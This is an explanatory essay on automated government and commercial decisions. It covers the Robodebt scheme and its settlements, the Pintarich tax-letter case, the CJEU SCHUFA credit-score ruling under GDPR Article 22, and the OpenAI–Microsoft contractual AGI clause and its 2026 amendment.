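In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, was advised in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. He signed the briefing on 20 February and asked the two departments to work on the idea and the necessary legislation.

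Eleven days later, a draft of the Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and claimed that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March. The plan was supposed to provide most of the A$1.7 billion in savings expected from a larger package over five years.

Cabinet approval gave the scheme a budget and political backing, but only Parliament could change the Social Security Act. The royal commission pointed out that changing it would have been awkward, because Parliament would have had to alter, years later, the basis on which people had received their benefits.

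By the start of 2017 newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services asked one of its own lawyers for new advice, which said the department could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient did not respond. The advice cited no statute or case for this. Officials gave it to the Ombudsman without the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed them, they handed over the earlier document but said the scheme had since changed to let recipients correct the data, although that had been part of the plan from the start. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the legislation, and the department, which had paused the system in January to make improvements, restarted it.

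The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the royal commission. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell, of Human Services, by intentionally misleading Social Services staff in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, of Social Services, by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

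It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The royal commission had made a different finding against him, that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. Justice Beach (2026) quotes this finding in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Beach noted that the tribunal rejected averaging in many cases. But a successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and the department went on averaging other people's income.

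### Refunds and two settlements

A class action began six days before the government conceded Amato's case. It settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and the court approved the terms the following June. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The royal commission later put the refunds at A$746 million.

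Murphy also declared that an averaged debt was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the department had relied solely on averaged tax data to find that someone had earned more than they reported, with no evidence that their pay was steady. The declaration covers far more people than Amato's orders did, but it does not forbid averaging for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight.

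The 2021 settlement added about A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest, with legal costs included. Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

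The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two class members sought to appeal against the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. This would amount to misfeasance in public office, which is difficult to prove. The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, so no court has ruled on the claim. Beach thought the case was stronger for the years after the start of 2017, when the problems were well known.

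He approved the new deal in June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement: A$475 million for compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. A$35 million of the compensation goes to the company that funded the appeal. People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss, or submit evidence of their losses and perhaps receive much more. Those who received a letter but never had an averaged debt get nothing. The settlement also covers people who suffered a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed. The royal commission knew of a number of suicides among people with alleged debts.

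TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include debts the government cancelled without collecting. The refunds and both settlements come to about A$1.4 billion.

Compensation again depends on people answering a letter. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave group members until 6 March 2026 to register or lose their claim, whereas the first settlement had required no registration. About 116,000 people registered. One objector told the court that vulnerable people might not realise they had to. Beach accepted registrations up to ten weeks late, and the administrator could hardly assess people's losses without hearing from them. But many people who never saw the original demand may have missed this notice too.

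### What changed when officers left the process

The government defended itself by pointing out that averaging was not new. Ministers were still insisting in 2017 that the system had not changed.

This is partly true. The department had matched its records against tax data for years, and its officers had sometimes averaged a person's income. But the royal commission found, as quoted by the Law Society Journal (LSJ), that they had done so "relatively seldom", and usually with the recipient's agreement. If a shop assistant on a fixed wage confirms that the average is right, it is good evidence of what she earned. If officers ever raised a debt from an average alone, that debt was no sounder than Amato's, and the age of the practice would not make it lawful.

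The legal error did not depend on automation. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of Robodebt, which also relied on tax data when recipients didn't respond.

Before Robodebt, the department reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing the largest discrepancies and the files most likely to contain an overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. This investigation was slow and expensive, but it was how the department found out whether there was a debt. Robodebt automated the process, and its savings depended on omitting the investigation.

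From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases it had previously reviewed in a year. It planned to examine 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. The royal commission thought the old reviews had probably recovered most of the money overpaid in those years. If so, a larger share of the remaining mismatches would have been innocent, and the department was giving each one less attention than before.

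Removing officers also removed people who might have noticed errors. An officer who rang a student and heard that she had worked only over the summer would have seen that her average was meaningless. Under Robodebt, the department received that information only through complaints, if at all. One long-serving employee told a journalist in January 2017 that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. According to a summary of her complaints, staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the department had to hire short-term staff without the necessary expertise to handle the flood of inquiries.

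Moynihan argues in *Robodebt* that automation can reduce costs and hassle for the public, so the scheme's failures are not a case against all automation. Moynihan's example is automatic renewal of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Like Robodebt, these renewals use software that acts on records when a person has not supplied information. If the software renews someone's insurance by mistake, the state bears the cost and can correct the record later. Under Robodebt, people who had needed income support bore the cost of mistakes, and the state took their money before anyone had checked.

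### Reforms since

The royal commission made 57 recommendations. Several would make it harder to hide legal advice. A proposal to Cabinet would have to include a statement of whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, along with any legal advice on that question. A department that left legal advice in draft would have to record why. The commission also recommended that officials have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Agencies would explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and publish their rules and algorithms so that experts could examine them. The commission also proposed a body to audit automated systems.

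Reform of advice has gone further than reform of automation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. It thought these changes should be enough to prevent the kind of corrupt conduct it had found.

The framework for automated decisions is still missing. Public consultation on it ended in January 2025, but the government has not said when a draft will appear, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a November 2026 report from the Vietnamese news agency Tin Tức TTXVN. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision about them, explain the grounds and let them seek a review. The House of Representatives was still considering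 the bill in November.

The same report describes a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, that Australia could repeat Robodebt. One of its examples is the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government uses to decide how much home care older people receive. The tool has often underestimated what they need, and assessors are not allowed to correct its result.

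## Whether a computer's output counts as a decision

People who received Robodebt notices wanted courts to find that a computer-generated demand had no legal basis. Joseph Pintarich, another Australian, wanted a court to hold the tax office to a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel more than A$300,000 of what he owed. He lost in 2018 because the judges found that nobody had decided to cancel anything. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score was a decision in its own right, although software had produced it and a bank had the final say on the loan. Pintarich wanted to keep the benefit of a computer's output, while the loan applicant wanted protection from one, so the two rulings are less opposed than they look.

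### A letter that its sender had not read

Pintarich had failed to file his tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to remit (cancel) all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer with legal authority to grant it in the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation. Because of an internal policy, Celantano wrongly believed he could remit at most A$75,000.

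The two men spoke by phone in early December. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that Pintarich had to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a "template bulk issue letter", and the system generated and sent the letter without his reading it. In the letter, which carried the Deputy Commissioner's name, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Celantano could not explain in court how the sentence about interest got into the letter.

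Pintarich's bank lent him the money relying on the letter, and he paid on the due date. When his accountant later asked for an update, Celantano said he was still reviewing the request to remit the interest. In May 2015 the office refused most of that request and demanded another A$344,604.90. It later told Pintarich it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it agreed to remit part of the interest, partly because the letter had led him to borrow. It would not remit the rest, noting that it had also sent him statements showing a growing balance, three of them before he paid.

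Pintarich argued that the office had used its power to remit in December 2014, so it had nothing left to decide in 2016. The office replied that nobody had made any decision about the interest in 2014.

### The mental-process test

All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was Pintarich's, that the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. Two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled against him. They held that a decision to remit interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had only decided to give Pintarich more time to pay the tax. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that, as a result, no earlier decision prevented the one made in 2016.

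The majority took their test from *Semunigus*, a refugee case. A tribunal member had signed a ruling and handed it to staff, and the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments later that day. The court had to decide whether the ruling was already final. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the dispute was only about the outward act. Pintarich's case clearly involved an outward act, and the dispute was about the mental process behind it, but the majority saw no reason not to apply the same test.

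They accepted that it does not fit every case. In an earlier case, two organisers had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. When the local council gave one a permit, it also refused the other, even if no official had thought about the refusal.

The statute gives the majority's view some support. It lets the Commissioner remit interest on late tax only if he is satisfied that certain conditions are met, for example that special circumstances make remission fair and reasonable. If a badly chosen template could cancel A$300,000 of interest, those conditions would have little effect. The majority said this might be a further reason to find no decision, but did not rely on it.

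The test is hard on people who receive official letters, because they can't see whether anyone reached the conclusion in the letter. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable. They answered that such mix-ups are unlikely to happen often, that an agency would usually need evidence to disown a letter, and that this letter had not expressly mentioned the request to remit. But evidence of what an officer was thinking will mostly come from the officer and the agency's own files. Celantano's account was believable because he had made a note of the phone call before the dispute began. Another agency might have less reliable evidence and just as strong a reason to disown its letter.

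### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr agreed that the majority had described how officials usually make decisions, but thought the description might rapidly be becoming "an artefact of the past". Government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He thought a court should ask whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision.

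On that approach Pintarich should have won. The office had given Celantano the request, he had authority to grant it, and he had deliberately used the office's system to send a letter about it. Kerr compared this to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without checking. The officer has still made a decision, though not the one he intended. A court order is likewise a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge meant. Kerr accepted that people can safely ignore a demand from an official with no authority to make it, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher.

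Under Kerr's approach, an agency could still undo some mistaken letters, because in some circumstances it can treat a decision with a serious legal defect as void and decide again. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to argue this and insisted that there had been no decision at all. If Kerr's view had prevailed, an agency in that position would have to show why its mistake was serious enough to undo the decision. That seems a fairer question than what an officer had in mind, because the recipient can contest it on equal terms.

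He also doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials and automated systems came to depend more on each other. That doubt looks well founded now that LLMs can draft letters. An agency can check a template once for everyone who will receive it, but an LLM may word each letter differently, and an officer who doesn't read the letter won't know what the agency has apparently promised.

The majority did not discuss cases in which a program acts without any officer's involvement. Read literally, their test would mean that no decision is made in those cases unless a statute provides otherwise. That would help a driver whose licence a program has suspended, but it would hurt someone whose benefit a program has approved.

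The case also did not settle whether the letter could have bound the tax office in some other way. At the hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office was estopped (barred from going back on a statement he had relied on). He did, but all three judges refused to let him add these arguments on appeal, because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised them at the trial. Kerr thought the arguments had potential merit.

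### SCHUFA and the missing explanation

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information about people's creditworthiness. Its software assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behavior to estimate how likely the person is to repay a loan. The SCHUFA case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law.

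According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender turned down OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them because it regarded these as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

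Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a ban that applies even if the person does not invoke it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

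The court went through the three conditions for the article to apply:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble mentions "a measure" that significantly affects someone, and the court thought this broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically from personal data, so this was not in dispute.
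3. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The court concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

The court wanted to close a gap that arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The GDPR entitles people who are subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank had made a decision, OQ could have demanded this information only from the bank, which generally would not have it. SCHUFA had the information but would not have had to provide it. The GDPR's other rules on automated decisions would not have applied to the score either.

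Under the ruling, a score counts as a decision only when a lender draws "strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, stresses that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how lenders use the scores. SCHUFA's obligations therefore depend, awkwardly, on what its customers do. If one bank rejects nearly everyone with a low score and another treats it as a minor factor, the same score may be a decision for the first bank's applicants but not for the second's. The court set no percentage for "strongly", so a credit agency may find it hard to know which of its scores count as decisions.

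Still, the court was right to look at the banks' behaviour. A score would remain only a technical finding if bank staff seriously considered each application before deciding. Where they almost never depart from the score, it in effect determines the outcome before they review the application. A token signature from a bank employee should not be enough to take the score outside Article 22.

The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether section 31 of Germany's data protection act authorised the scoring, so OQ did not win outright. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, because that section regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU did not find that her score was wrong or that she should have had the loan.

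In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court returned to the question of what explanation people are owed. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A credit agency therefore can't settle the matter by citing trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had tried to do with OQ.

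### Each rule on the other's facts

The Australian test concerns whether a public authority has used a statutory power, while Article 22 concerns what happens to people's data. Applying each rule to the other case shows what the rule is for, although no court would do this.

| | Pintarich's letter | OQ's score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's test in *Pintarich* | No decision, because nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest | No decision, because nobody at SCHUFA had considered her case |
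| Kerr's test | A decision, because it came from normal practice and looked like one | Probably no decision, because most people would see it as information for a bank |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Probably not covered, because an officer handled the case and entered the details | A decision, if the lender draws strongly on it |

The mental-process test would leave OQ without protection from SCHUFA. If the bank's software rejected her application with no employee involved, the test could leave her without protection from the bank too, because nobody there would have reached a conclusion either. Her position would be weaker the less human thought went into refusing her, whereas Article 22 applies because no human was involved.

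Kerr's test works better for the automatic refusal, which anyone would recognise as a decision, than for the credit score, which it would probably not count as one. Kerr was concerned with how an official act looks to the people who receive it, and the applicant may never see the credit agency's most important act, which is calculating the score.

Article 22 would not have helped Pintarich even if software had handled his case from start to finish, because it gives people ways to challenge an automated decision and he wanted to enforce one. If he had asked for a human to intervene, that human might well have been Celantano, who would have told him the letter was a mistake. Pintarich's bank relied heavily on the letter, much as lenders rely on SCHUFA's scores, but that reliance helps only someone who wants to be free of the output.

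A rule for official letters therefore needs to give people who act reasonably on a favourable letter some assurance that the agency can't simply disown it, and give people who receive an unfavourable one a way to make somebody look at their case. If a court defines "decision" to deal with only one of these problems, it can make the other worse.

### Statutes that settle the question in advance

A legislature can avoid the argument over mental processes by passing a law that treats a computer's output as an official's decision. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example, under which decisions by computer programs count as those of a government agency.

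Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's drafting guidance, a provision of this kind must set out which administrative actions the system may take and nominate, by position or title, a person who has ultimate responsibility. It typically provides that a decision made by the system "is taken to be made by" that person, usually the minister or the head of the agency. If the agency is a separate legal entity, the provision can name the agency.

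If the tax statute had contained such a provision for remitting interest, and an authorised system had granted Pintarich's request, the law would have treated the grant as the Deputy Commissioner's even if no officer had thought about it. But the provision would have helped him only if it authorised the system that produced his letter to make that decision. That system was built to print correspondence, and a legislature would be unlikely to give it the power to remit interest.

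These provisions also apply to the system's mistakes. A wrongful refusal becomes the named official's decision, although that official has probably never heard of the applicant. This gives the applicant someone to take to court, which is an advantage over an output that belongs to nobody, but it does not mean that anyone has considered the case. Such laws therefore often let an official substitute a new decision for the computer's, and OPC tells agencies to work out whether people can have the new decision reviewed too.

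Germany instead restricts which decisions a computer may make on its own. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act excludes matters that involve discretion or a margin of judgement, and it doesn't attribute an automated act to a named official. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, traces the fully automated administrative act to a 2016 law on tax procedure and reports that most German states have adopted section 35a for their own authorities. The tax and social security codes are more permissive and allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the individual case.

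Under the test in section 35a, software could not have decided Pintarich's request, because an officer who must judge whether it would be "fair and reasonable" to cancel someone's interest has considerable discretion. The section would not apply to OQ's score, since SCHUFA is a private company and a credit score is not an administrative act.

Australian drafters are not forbidden to automate discretion, but OPC advises agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department first and notes that Senate committees will check whether a system might apply fixed criteria to decisions that officials ought to make on the merits of each case. The 2026 disability support bill would allow broad automation of discretion. According to iTnews, its explanatory memorandum defines the "evaluative" decisions that computers could make to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming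 "a state of mind".

That last phrase would remove the difficulty in *Pintarich* by treating a computer, in law, as if it had reached a conclusion. It would not provide the attention to a person's circumstances that lawmakers intend when they require an official to be satisfied of something. Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review and needed much better safeguards against wrong decisions.

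### Australian reforms up to late 2026

Aged care shows why having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. Human assessors gather the information that goes into the Integrated Assessment Tool for home care. iTnews reported that the health department received 834 requests for internal review between November 2025, when the tool became mandatory, and July 2026. By then, the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not. The assessors engage in a mental process, but until they can override the tool, their conclusions don't determine the result.

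Australia still has no general framework for automated decisions, and the government has asked the Attorney-General to lead work on one. The earlier consultation drew 20 survey responses and more than 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. Kate Chaney's pending bill would put such a framework into law.

People can challenge an automated decision only if they know that a computer was involved, and Australian agencies have disclosed little about their use of automation. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) looked at the websites of 23 federal agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. According to Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*, 17% disclosed that they automated decisions, 43% did not mention the subject, and none had published a policy on it.

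A change to the Privacy Act takes effect on 10 December 2026. Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains that organisations covered by the Act will then have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decision they leave to computer programs, if the decisions could significantly affect someone and the programs use personal information. The duty also applies when a program does something "substantially and directly related" to making a decision. This wording could cover a credit score even if a bank employee makes the final choice, so it partly addresses the same problem as the SCHUFA ruling. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) opened a consultation in May on how to apply the new duty, including what "substantially and directly related" should mean.

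The Australian duty gives people much less than Article 22. An applicant in OQ's position could read in a privacy policy that a program helps decide on loans and what kinds of personal information it uses. The policy would not have to explain how the program arrived at her score, and the new duty would not entitle her to have a person reconsider it.

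## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The judges in the tax and credit-score cases had to work out afterwards whether anyone had made a decision. Companies can settle such questions in advance by contract, choosing a trigger and naming who decides when it has occurred. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which has invested about US$13 billion in OpenAI, tied some of Microsoft's rights to a technical milestone called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means an AI system that can match humans across most kinds of intellectual work. In April 2026 the companies apparently dropped the milestone from their contract. That September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company had reached AGI.

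### An exception for AGI

When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI was a nonprofit with a new for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the public wording from that announcement to the clause's apparent end. The definition of AGI came from OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of principles in which the term means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

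The contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement from 2019 defines AGI in almost exactly the charter's words.

OpenAI treated AGI separately because its stated mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and unlimited access to its technology might have given Microsoft too much power, as *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* explains. OpenAI's website said Microsoft had agreed to leave AGI technologies and their governance to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity".

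VentureBeat reported in late 2023 that the six members of the nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system, because they applied only to pre-AGI technology. Willison describes this as Microsoft's rights becoming void, but OpenAI's published wording was narrower. Under it, Microsoft would apparently have kept the older models but had no claim to the new one.

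The charter's definition is hard to apply. Suppose a system writes software and fills in tax returns better than most professionals but can't repair a boiler or calm a frightened patient. Whether it outperforms people at "most" valuable work depends on whether one counts occupations, hours or wages, and whether one includes physical work. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If so, a large pay rise for nurses could change whether a system meets the definition, even if the system itself stays the same.

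### The reported US$100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported a much more specific test, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to TechCrunch's summary of the report, which Willison quotes, the test came from an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the two companies. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to. The documents put these at about US$100 billion. The public knows of this test only through the press.

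The reported profit test makes more sense as protection for investors than as a definition of intelligence. It sounds absurd as a definition, and Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* objects that the companies could simply have tied their deal to profits. OpenAI had capped what investors could earn so that most of the profit beyond the cap would go towards its mission. If it could declare AGI early, it could withhold its most valuable product from Microsoft, which had paid for much of the work. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of US$92 billion. The reported test would have prevented OpenAI from taking AGI out of the deal until its systems could earn investors their full share.

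The profit test would still have been a poor measure of what an AI system can do. The reported figure is a total, so a company making US$10 billion a year in profit would reach it in ten years with a system that never improved. A far more capable system might never reach it if competitors sold something similar and drove prices down. The test would also have required judgement, because a system's *ability* to generate profits doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Someone would have to forecast how much the system could earn, over how many years and at what cost.

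### From the board to an expert panel

Having OpenAI's board decide whether the company had reached AGI created a conflict of interest. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, and three of the six directors, including Altman and Brockman, worked for the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that giving a board this decision was unusual but that he saw no legal obstacle. He also thought a "big dispute" was possible, because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission.

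On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* contrasts this with the earlier arrangement, in which OpenAI alone could pull the trigger. The same agreement attached different rights to different events:

- Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and would now include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
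- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself, limits on computing power would apply until OpenAI *declared* AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including those of its Azure cloud service to host access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software, would last "until" AGI. OpenAI did not specify whether this meant declaration or verification.

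In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement the same day that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026).

Two months later the companies amended the contract again. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20% of the revenue that the arrangement covers. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

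| | Who decided | What depended on AGI | What depended on a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early terms, as OpenAI described them in 2023 | OpenAI's board | Whether Microsoft's licences and commercial terms covered a system | No date in OpenAI's description |
| October 2025, unchanged in February 2026 | OpenAI declared; the panel verified | Declaration: end of computing limits. Verification: end of revenue share and research rights. One or the other: end of exclusivity | Research rights end after 2030 at the latest; model and product rights end after 2032 |
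| April 2026 | Apparently nobody | Apparently nothing | Payments end after 2030, or earlier at the cap; non-exclusive licence ends after 2032 |

OpenAI did not mention the AGI clause or the panel in the April announcement. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, read it the same way. Their reading is very likely right for the payments but less certain for Microsoft's rights to research methods, which the announcement left out.

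### "I do think we're there"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer programs by itself, on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, 2026), but he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). When asked at the press briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard.

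Brockman's statement that Astra had reached AGI was a capability claim. A declaration would have been a formal act by OpenAI under its contract with Microsoft. If the panel had then concluded that the declaration was correct, that would have been a verified determination, and the revenue share would have ended under the contract. By September 2026, Brockman could make the capability claim without triggering a declaration, a determination or the end of the revenue share.

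If Brockman had made the same remark in March, OpenAI and Microsoft might have argued over whether it was a declaration. OpenAI had not told the public what form a declaration had to take. Microsoft might have wanted the remark to count, because a declaration would have lifted the limits on its computing power while the revenue share continued until the panel agreed. A company president speaking at a product launch can sound as official as the tax office's letter to Pintarich, but Brockman gave a personal view and invited others to disagree, which would have been an unusual way to exercise a contractual right.

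The trigger also assumed that AGI would arrive at a particular moment. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman thought AGI had arrived in bits and pieces. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI had originally expected a moment everyone would recognise. If AGI arrives gradually, any date for stopping payments is partly a choice, even if experts with nothing to gain set it.

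Altman went further than Brockman. Before the launch he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that a declaration would have no significance, according to Information Age. That fairly described OpenAI's contractual position in September, but under the terms in force until late April, a declaration could have led to the end of its payments to Microsoft.

### What the panel would have solved

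An independent panel would have dealt with the conflict of interest. It would have kept OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights just by announcing AGI, and Microsoft from blocking a sound declaration just by disagreeing. Commercial contracts often refer a disputed question, such as the value of a business, to an outside expert for this reason. The panel would also have had to make a determination before the test results had any consequences, a step that Robodebt lacked.

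It is unclear how independent the panel would have been. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or what they meant by AGI. TechRadar also asked who would choose the members. If both companies had to approve every expert, the panel might have been fair to both, but nobody outside the contract would have had a say. The process also began only when OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI had chosen not to declare it, for example to avoid attention from regulators, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

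A panel cannot make up for a missing or unsuitable measure. An expert who values a business can use accounting standards and the prices of similar companies, but nothing comparable exists for AGI. The evidence on Astra would have left the experts much to settle for themselves. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% on the standard test, which didn't. Experts could reasonably disagree about which result matters, since a person doing a job remembers what they have just tried. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

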